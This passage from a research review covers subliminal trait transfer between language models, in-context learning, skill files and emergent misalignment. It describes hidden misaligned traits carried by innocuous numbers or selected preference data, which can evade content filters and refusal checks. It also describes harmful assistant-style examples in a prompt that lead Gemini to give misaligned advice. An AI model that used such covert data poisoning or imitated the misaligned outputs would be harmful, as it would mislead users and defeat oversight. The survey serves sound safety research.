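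To test whether G predicts learning, Liu and colleagues trained models for one step on each of 1,000 responses. The correlation between a response's G and the model's shift towards the trait was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the responses into ten groups by G and trained one student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation across groups was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase comes from averaging out noise in individual responses, and ten students is a small sample. The researchers also added a penalty that kept the student from drifting towards the trait during training. When the student was trained on numbers from a malicious teacher, the penalty cut the share of misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, which is stronger evidence that the drift causes the behaviour.

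If the effect comes from many weak signals, more data should make it both stronger and more specific. Dong and colleagues found that it does. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative for only two of 16 teachers. A student of a tiger-loving teacher might favour lions, for example. With 40,000 examples, the intended animal gained the most for 14 of 16. Too little data may therefore explain some of the cases in which Zhao and Zhong saw a related trait gain more than the teacher's own.

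Repeating the same examples did not have this effect. Dong and colleagues trained every student for 18,750 steps and varied how many different lists it saw. On their measure, the hidden trait rose from 2.03 with 10,000 different lists to 7.41 with 60,000. The students improved only slightly at the intended task of continuing the lists, so a developer who watched only that task would notice little difference between them.

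A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. A teacher prompted to be evil wrote only lists of numbers, and students trained on those lists then answered open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Judging models rated 10.7% of answers unsafe after training on 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control student. On directly harmful requests, the students were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal. A check for hidden traits could therefore miss the problem if it uses only a small sample of the data or measures only refusals.

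### Does the effect depend on LoRA and the prompt?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, partly because the effect depends on LoRA's rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect first rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. Like Nief and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found no effect with full fine-tuning, in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also found none when they replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same learning rate for every weight.

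Tang and colleagues' contrary result came from Pythia-160M, where full fine-tuning worked even with plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The experiments differ in other ways that probably matter:

| | Nief and colleagues | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Instruction-tuned, 4 to 7 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Base model, 160 million parameters |
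| Source of the teacher's trait | System prompt | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Measure of the trait | Share of sampled answers naming the animal | Share of sampled answers naming the animal | Probability of the animal as the next token |
| Transfer under full fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |

Tang and colleagues' measure is more sensitive because a probability can rise well before the animal starts to appear in sampled answers. Full fine-tuning also changes nearly 50 times as many parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model as in Pythia-160M, yet the standard dataset for both was 10,000 lists. The larger model may have more ways to fit those lists without acquiring the trait.

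Dong and colleagues' results support this explanation. With 10,000 lists, LoRA transferred animal preferences only weakly at rank 32, scoring 0.41 compared with 2.86 at rank 8. With 80,000 lists, the rank 32 score rose to 3.18. They also found transfer under full fine-tuning when the training data were filtered answers to ordinary instructions instead of numbers, so LoRA is not necessary. The failures at high ranks are better evidence that 10,000 lists are too few, or that the other training settings were wrong for those ranks, than that the effect requires LoRA.

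Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts holds up better. The rank-32 student was trained with Qwen's default prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". It named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt, 12.9% without it, and 19.9% with a similar prompt that named ChatGPT instead.

They then switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on at every other token produced very little. The student had apparently learned to add something like a steering vector whenever it processed that word. This is an easy way to fit the training data, since the prompt is the same in every example while the numbers change. The result also fits Blank and colleagues' account well, though the two papers emphasize different things.

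Tang and colleagues' success with Pythia isn't evidence against this, because base models have no system prompt to change. Liu and colleagues' results don't test it either, because they trained and tested their students under the same default prompt. A student that doesn't show the trait under an application's own prompt could still show it under the prompt used in training.

### Which models can teach which

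Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students using different pairs of models to find out what a teacher and student need to have in common. In some pairs, the two models had the same starting weights but saw their pretraining data in a different order or were pretrained on different text. In others, the models had different starting weights, sizes or architectures. A run counted as a success if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

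| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median effect among successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
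| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

In every kind of pair, successes were far more common than chance would explain. Pythia models with different starting weights and data order had 5,010 successes, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. So transfer does not require the same starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, but it is usually much weaker without them. The medians overstate the typical effect because they leave out every unsuccessful run. The cross-architecture median of 2.5 points therefore doesn't show that those pairs work better than Pythia pairs with a median of 0.8, since a smaller share of the cross-architecture runs succeeded.

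In Pythia, shared starting weights mattered more than shared data order, which is consistent with the mathematical argument. In OLMo, sharing the same pretraining text helped at least as much as sharing starting weights. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

These small effects may help explain why other researchers failed to find transfer between different models. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of four other sizes on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that favored cats. The share of answers naming cats changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points, compared with a gain of 65.7 points in a student the same size as the teacher. They also found no clear transfer between Qwen and OLMo. A median effect of one or two points, in fewer than one run in five, would be easy to miss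 in such tests.

Teaching and learning a trait also seem to be separate abilities. Tang and colleagues paired copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in pretraining. One copy, from step 85,000, taught later copies well but learned little. The researchers gave each copy one score as a teacher and one as a student. Multiplying the teacher's score by the student's, with a correction for how close the two copies were in training, explained at least 90% of the variation in pairs not used to fit the scores. So if one student doesn't pick up a trait, that doesn't show that the teacher's data are safe for others.

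When the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its written tokens, differences between models matter less. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia pairs of different sizes and pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. The text contained no references to bears, but words related to bears were often among the teacher's most likely next tokens. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, transfer from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia almost disappeared. Much of this transfer therefore came from information visible in the teacher's probabilities, which a filter on the text cannot remove.

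Large amounts of data can also overcome differences between models. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen model that it was Claude, GPT, Llama, Mistral or Qwen, and had it write unrelated data with all such names removed. Students built on Google's Gemma and trained on this data ranked the assigned identity first for all five names. This took 20,000 examples for the Qwen identity and 100,000 for Claude and GPT. Animal and plant preferences passed less reliably between these model families. The study also trained control students on data from the unprompted Qwen. These controls matter because ordinary Qwen data also shifted Gemma's answers.

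### Traits passed on by choosing data

A teacher can also pass on a trait without writing any of the student's training data. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) start with an existing preference dataset, in which each prompt has a preferred response and a rejected one. The teacher, given a system prompt that describes the trait, scores each pair, and the student trains on the highest-scoring fraction.

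For a prompt p, preferred response r⁺, rejected response r⁻ and trait prompt s, the score is

[log P(r⁺ | s, p) − log P(r⁻ | s, p)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

Suppose two answers are about repairing a pump. Without the trait prompt, the teacher assigns a log-probability of −40.0 to the preferred answer and −42.0 to the rejected one, a difference of 2.0. With a prompt about loving owls, the log-probabilities become −40.5 and −43.0, a difference of 2.5. The difference grows by 0.5, which is the pair's score, even though neither answer mentions owls. The student then trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

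Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with an approximation. They treat each example and each system prompt as a vector, with about 10,000 dimensions, and assume that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

Here ψ depends only on the example and φ only on the system prompt. The trait corresponds to the direction φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty prompt, and a response's score measures how far its example points that way. Most examples point slightly towards or away from any trait. Choosing only those that point towards it makes these small effects add up, while their other effects largely cancel. If 10,000 chosen examples each contribute 0.05 towards the trait and about ±1 at random along another direction, the total is 500 towards the trait and only about 100 along the other direction.

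Aden-Ali and colleagues prompted a teacher model to answer in Spanish, then had it score a dataset that contained no Spanish. A student trained on the part selected using those scores answered in Spanish. The researchers also passed on preferences for animals and the persona of an evil ruler, and they report that the effects reach students from other model families. Hu and colleagues confirmed that training on pairs chosen for flattery or misalignment strengthened those traits more than training on random pairs from the same dataset.

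This kind of data may carry traits between model families more easily because it is ordinary text. Two models trained on much of the same human writing probably agree about which answers go slightly better with flattery or with Spanish, but have little reason to agree about which numbers go with owls. That would also make the signal less hidden than one in numbers. Hu and colleagues' search recovered system prompts describing the trait when it was run on the chosen pairs, but not when it was run on random pairs. A flattering teacher may favour the slightly more agreeable of two answers. A reader could miss that difference in any one pair, but it is still part of what the text means.

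Transfer also seems to depend on whether the student's own probabilities respond to the trait in the data. Liu and colleagues replaced some of a student's examples during training. Choosing replacements by the student's current value of G led to a stronger preference than choosing them at random in all six combinations of model and trait they tried, though the size of the gain varied widely.

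## Learning from another model's text in the prompt

A student model's gains from a teacher's text in its prompt depend on how earlier training prepared it to use such text. Examples in a prompt can help the student identify a task it learned in training or pick up a new rule. Researchers separate these two effects by changing the labels on the examples.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

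Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by one review without a label. In the random-label test, experimenters shuffle the labels but still mark the student against the correct answer. A student that does well must have recognised the task from the reviews and the label words, because the shuffled pairings carry no information. In the swapped-label test, every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The student has to label the last review the same way, so recognising the task as ordinary sentiment analysis leads to the wrong answer.

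Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely lowered accuracy on many classification tasks, which suggested that models were recognizing the task rather than learning it from the labels. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that larger models could also follow swapped labels. Results for small models still conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot follow swapped labels, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned them on one group of tasks, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. Both could be right, because the second paper measured improvement, and a model can improve while still getting many answers wrong.

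In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model also needed far more examples to adopt swapped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. Recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one may use different parts of the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate sets of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for the two abilities.

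Whether a model can learn a new rule from a prompt depends on how varied its training was. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a linear rule from 50 numerical examples. Each rule was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on rules from the region they had trained on. At wider angles, they did about equally well on every rule, even those at least 55° from any training rule. In ten dimensions, however, a 120° region covers about 94% of all directions, so training had already covered most of the range of possible rules.

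Even recognizing what the examples in a prompt have in common can require its own training. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model has to infer that each landmark is followed by its country, then recall "Greece". In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts of this kind. It could recall them when the surrounding words indicated the attribute, but scored near zero when it had to infer the attribute from examples alone. After fine-tuning on such examples for half of the subjects, it also succeeded on the other half, whose facts it had already stored but could not previously recall from examples.

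### How examples act inside the model

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose a teacher's solution mentions a "Zorvex pump" and the name "Zorvex" comes up again later. Treating each word as one token, the mechanism works like this:

1. At the first "pump", an attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous word, "Zorvex", to the activations.
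2. At the second "Zorvex", an induction head in a later layer finds the token that carries this information, which is "pump".
3. The induction head copies "pump" forward, which makes it more probable as the next word.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "pump" and the second "Zorvex" share no information before the first step. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a trained language model, where previous-token heads feed three induction heads.

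A model given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" can answer "Lima", which it can't have copied from the prompt. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model condenses the examples into a task vector. To test this, researchers save the model's activations at the last arrow, then insert them at the arrow of a prompt without examples, such as "Kenya →". If the model then answers "Nairobi", the saved activations encoded the task of naming a country's capital. A task vector is therefore like a steering vector produced by the prompt. Todd and colleagues' function vectors (2024) are similar but combine the outputs of several attention heads.

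*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads and the heads that build function vectors are distinct but correlated. Vasudeva and colleagues' small transformer formed compact representations of the task during the fine-tuning that taught it to use examples. Another account treats in-context learning as a form of gradient descent inside the network.

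### From copying to composing

A correct answer usually doesn't show whether a model copied a similar example or combined several pieces of information. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which copying and combining give different answers. The prompt defines an ending for each of four words: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. It then shows three of the four combinations of size and number, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt.

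The researchers compared the probabilities that 17 models gave to these two answers. Six models put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied answer, and eight put at most 30% on it. Model size did not determine which answer a model favored, since a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model composed.

The researchers used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B to study how composing develops. They blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time and measured how far the balance between the two answers moved. Early in pretraining, the ending in the closest example mattered most. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested word "many" came to matter more. But the model did not beat chance at choosing among the four combinations until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the right form without being given options until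 about 3.6 trillion. Of 16 series of saved models, four finished clearly above chance and eleven did not.

Training on examples of composition taught a small model to compose, while suppressing the attention heads that promote copying did not. When synthetic documents that define endings and then use them made up 3% of the further training data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's preference for the copied answer fell from 82% to almost nothing within 50 million tokens.

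In another experiment, a language model rewrote real documents as exercises, each giving a definition of a label or rule followed by a question about it. Compared with fine-tuning on the original documents, fine-tuning on these exercises raised the same student's accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on one set of questions and 3.7 on another. It did not change the student's performance on the word-ending task. Training on a teacher's text can make a student better at using later prompts, but in this study the student improved only on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

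### Reading another model's reasoning

A teacher model can pass on a skill through a prompt only if it can put the skill into text and the student model can act on that text. Short prompts of examples failed to convey a random function that a student had partly learned from unrelated training data. The teacher and student do not need to share weights, an architecture or even a vocabulary, because each splits the text into its own tokens.

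A trained model's written reasoning can give its base model much of the benefit of training. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to repair programs with small edits. When researchers put its reasoning about a bug in the context of the untrained base model, the base model recovered 73% of the gain in pass rate from training, and its average edit shrank from 13.7 lines to 6.5. The reasoning was about the same bug the base model then repaired, so it may have contained most of the solution. The result doesn't show that the base model could repair another bug without such reasoning.

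Good solvers do not always write reasoning that weaker models can use. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, longer and longer parts of each trace and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12, at 81%, but its traces ranked eleventh in usefulness to the small models. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B ranked eighth in accuracy and second in usefulness.

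The pattern is only a tendency. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy but first in usefulness. Trace length explains little of the correlation, which was still −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length. However, models that wrote short traces with little repetition tended to be less useful to weak models, perhaps because such traces skip steps that a weak model cannot fill in.

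A weak model's text can also mislead a stronger one. In *Allspark* (2026), a teacher model and a student model take turns adding to a shared line of reasoning. An ordinary weak teacher lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy in mathematics and other reasoning. A teacher trained with a smaller student whose weights stayed fixed barely changed the larger student's accuracy in mathematics and improved its other reasoning. Helping another model thus seems to be partly a separate skill from solving problems.

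### Skill files that models write

Developers increasingly keep procedures in skill files, which AI agents read while they work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a skill as a folder with a short description, instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The software running the agent shows it the descriptions but loads a skill's instructions only when the agent requests them.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and software on 87 tasks. Skill files written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own files before starting the task, which lowered the pass rate by 8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no files. Agents sometimes wrote incorrect files with confidence, and in other cases never opened the files they had written.

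Files work better when a model bases them on a record of what succeeded and failed. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, had Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters attempt 200 spreadsheet tasks. Each model then analysed its own attempts, and either improved a skill file from Anthropic or built one from a rough draft that a model had written from general knowledge. Both models used the resulting files on 200 new tasks:

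| Skill file | Tasks solved by the 122B model | Tasks solved by the 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Anthropic's file | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Anthropic's file, improved by the 122B model | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Anthropic's file, improved by the 35B model | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Model's draft | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Model's draft, improved by the 122B model | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Model's draft, improved by the 35B model | 34.5% | 24.5% |

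Comparing the 122B model's files with the 35B model's own shows how much the stronger writer contributed. When the models started from the draft, the 122B model's file helped the 35B model 11 points more than its own file did. When they started from Anthropic's file, the difference was only about one point, so most of the improvement there came from studying attempts, whichever model did it, and little came from the stronger model's knowledge.

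The strongest model does not always write the most helpful skill files. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write skill files from the records of six models, and tested each file on the model whose record it came from, in five kinds of work. A quarter of the pairings did worse with the file than without it, and in simulated household tasks almost half did. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks without a file but wrote the least helpful files. They added 1.7 points on average, compared with 5.9 for those written by the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

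The quality of the recorded work also mattered. The same model wrote two spreadsheet files, one based on GPT-5.4's attempts and the other on a 9-billion-parameter model's attempts. The first improved the scores of all six models that read it, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the second lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points.

Bad files are hard to spot by reading them. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two files would work better, it was right 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the files differed by at least 5 points in practice, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Its accuracy over all pairs rose to 73.8% when it was given criteria such as whether a file names specific failures. The researchers had derived those criteria from the same collection of files, so accuracy on new files would probably be lower. Better evidence for the criteria is that writers who were given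 them produced more helpful files in all nine combinations tested, by 1.55 points on average.

### When a procedure suits only strong readers

Anthropic's file helped the 122B model in *Trace2Skill* and halved the 35B model's score. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that several public files helped GPT-5.4 but often hurt weaker models. They suspected that GPT-5.4 was supplying steps the files left out. In one spreadsheet task, a weaker model stopped checking once the formulas had recalculated without an error, and did not reopen the workbook to look at the cells it had changed.

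The researchers ran a strong and a weak model on the same 20 or so training tasks. Another model compared the records of their runs step by step, and an editing model added what the weak one had missed to the file. They repeated this up to six times and kept the version that scored best on separate validation tasks. The strong model was GPT-5.4 for the first six rows below and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 for the last two.

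| Weak model and task | No file | Original file | Adapted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, questions on US Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, questions on US Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
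| GPT-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

The original file hurt performance in six of the eight rows, and the adapted file reversed the harm in all six. Compared with no file, though, the adapted file made a large difference only in the first row. GPT-4.1-mini's gain on Treasury documents is one question out of 70.

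The strong model's example accounts for only part of these gains. Another method that learned only from the weak model's failures scored 0 to 12 points lower. The adapted spreadsheet files even raised GPT-5.4's own score, from 67.5% to 76.5% and 81.3%, so some of the added steps would have helped any model that read them.

Weak models also fail to follow steps that a file does spell out. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 tasks on which human-written files helped stronger models much more than weak ones. In 86% of the weak models' failed runs, the model had broken a requirement stated in the file. Three weak models averaged 0.294 with the original files. Their average rose to 0.387 when Kimi-K3, a stronger model, rewrote the files with clearer actions and checks, but fell to 0.271 when the weak models did the rewriting themselves.

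The researchers picked these 103 tasks out of 607 because they showed a gap between strong and weak models. Over all 607, files gave every model a small gain with no clear pattern, so the problem is less general than the 103 tasks suggest. Choosing tasks that weak models had done badly on could also make a later improvement look larger than it was, but this effect would have raised the scores with the weak models' own rewrites too.

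Examples inside a file can also cause problems. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reports that files for software engineering did harm when their templates overrode the task's instructions. In *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), seven models followed 93% to 99% of a file's rules when it was the only file in the prompt, but only 61% to 62% when the prompt also included a second file for the same job. Most outputs followed one file and ignored the other. The worked example in each file caused this, an effect similar to the copying in the word-ending task. When both files ended with an example that satisfied both sets of rules, only 1% to 15% of outputs followed one file and ignored the other.

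### Misbehaviour from examples in a prompt

Dispositions pass through prompts too. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues showed that examples of such behaviour in a prompt can have the same effect without any training.

Such a prompt exposes the model to harmful text and also gives it a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented Gemini 3.1 Pro with eight pieces of harmful advice on finance or extreme sports, either as an assistant's earlier answers to users or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. Another model judged whether each answer was coherent and clearly misaligned.

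When the prompt presented the advice as documents, fewer than 1% of responses were misaligned. Presenting it as an assistant's answers raised that share by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The gap appeared with all ten sets of advice the researchers tried for each subject, and remained when they dropped every question related to money, danger, medicine or the law. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model that had seen the advice as an assistant's answers recommended cutting off social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adjustment.

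The layout of questions and answers wasn't the cause, because the same layout had no effect when its heading described the answers as bad examples. An explicit request to continue in the style of the text did have an effect, even when the text came as documents. The researchers combined this request with harmful and safe documents of matching length:

| Documents in the prompt | Request to continue in their style | Misaligned answers, finance | Misaligned answers, sports |
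|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Harmful content and an invitation to continue it were therefore both necessary. The researchers acknowledge that this could be ordinary instruction-following, since a model that follows instructions well will imitate bad text when prompted to. That explanation fits the table better than it does the original experiment, where only the form of the prompt suggested imitation.

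Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. The source of the text affected some models' answers. When asked to continue, Gemini imitated harmful advice about equally often whether it appeared as the assistant's earlier answers or as a software tool's output. Grok gave misaligned answers in 35.2% of cases when financial advice came from the assistant, but in fewer than 2% when the same text came from a tool.

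These distinctions matter for agents that read records of other agents' work, because merging tool outputs and past answers into one transcript removes the information about where each came from. Developers can also tell the model how to treat the text. When Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the harmful block as untrusted evidence, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero (none in 105). This held for both kinds of attack they tried, one using financial advice and the other sports advice. They did not test optimised or multi-turn attacks.

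## The same material in the prompt and in the weights

A developer with four solved pump problems can put them in a student's prompt or fine-tune the student on them. Some researchers have argued that these two routes are nearly the same process. If they were the same, the choice would affect only cost and convenience. The evidence for this view gets weaker at each step of the argument. The first step is that attention can carry out gradient descent in small networks. The second supposes that language models process their prompts in a similar way, and the third concludes that the same examples should teach a model the same thing by either route.

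### Gradient descent inside attention

The best-known version of the idea comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They gave a network pairs of numbers that follow a linear rule, then a new input. Suppose the rule is y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, gives

w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

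so the prediction for a new input x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). An attention layer can calculate the same sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one, which gives xᵢ · x, and uses the result to weight the value yᵢ that it carries forward. For an exact match the layer has to leave out the softmax that attention normally applies.

For example, with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent sets w to 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3 and predicts 3 × 3 = 9. The attention layer multiplies the new input by the input in each pair, which gives 3 and 6. It then multiplies these results by the matching outputs and also predicts 0.2 × (3 × 3 + 6 × 6) = 9, without changing any weight in the network.

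When the researchers trained one such layer on random regression problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of a single gradient step. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no layer of this kind can do better on such problems. Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the loss. The first step of the argument therefore holds for networks trained only on regression. Von Oswald's team expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

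### From regression to language models

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) applied the idea to language models and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. It compared in-context learning with a restricted form of fine-tuning that takes one step on each example, in the order the examples appear in the prompt.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that a network's ability to imitate gradient descent doesn't show that language models do it. At the width of LLaMA-7B, the regression construction needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but LLaMA's real matrices are much denser. The construction also has to divide by the number of examples, which changes from prompt to prompt.

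Prompting and fine-tuning also differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order. Reordering the same eight news-classification examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's output probabilities more than reordering them did when the researchers fine-tuned on them one at a time.

Another comparison is less convincing. LLaMA's ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But fine-tuned copies of the model that differed only in learning rate or length of training also had few top tokens in common, so this test would also count two runs of gradient descent as different processes. The fine-tuning also worked badly, with the model classifying 42% of news articles correctly after training on eight examples, compared with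 69% after training on 512.

Later work found an exact equivalence, but of a weaker kind. In each layer of a transformer, the output of attention enters a further network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be that output for some token without the prompt, and a′ the output with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the prompt has the same effect as adding

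ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The added matrix has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to current designs such as Gemma and Llama. In Gemma 3, the altered weights without the prompt gave almost the same probabilities as the original weights with it.

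However, the change depends on a, so the model would need a different change for each token. In one dimension, if W is 2 and the prompt raises a from 1 to 3, the weight has to become 6. If the prompt raises a from 2 to 3 for another token, the weight has to become 3. Fine-tuning has to produce one set of weights for all tokens.

Dherin's team also write these changes as steps of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. Their stronger evidence again comes from regression, where the changes implied by the prompt pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. In a one-layer model, a single fixed change fitted to many sample queries also came close to reproducing the prompt's effect on new queries.

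### Conclusions the text does not state

Researchers can also compare what a model can do with the same material in its prompt and after finetuning, without studying the mechanism. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using made-up material that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, so current models may behave differently.

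One dataset pairs invented celebrities with descriptions. Daphne Barrington, for example, is described as the director of a film that doesn't exist. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. In the test, the model had to match the description to one of four names. It was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but nearly always wrong after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

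The score was near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the training data also contained a second group of celebrities, whose descriptions sometimes came before their names. The fine-tuned model had learned that those names follow descriptions, so it chose them whatever the description was. The low score therefore reflects this learned pattern as well as the model's failure to make the inference.

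Elsewhere the gap was smaller:

- **Nonsense reversals.** The model learned statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The prompt still won, but by less. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompt route much worse, so unfamiliar words may be part of the reason.
- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance and the prompt did much better again.
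- **A larger body of knowledge.** The researchers wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for everything. The prompt had a moderate lead on reversals and syllogisms. It helped very little with categories about which the documents gave only one fact.

In the last of these, fine-tuned models scored above chance on reversals. Related facts can support the reversed statement, as "eagles have wings" does for "eagles are a type of bird". A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on these syllogisms with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, so the advantage of the prompt also depends on how well the model can use it.

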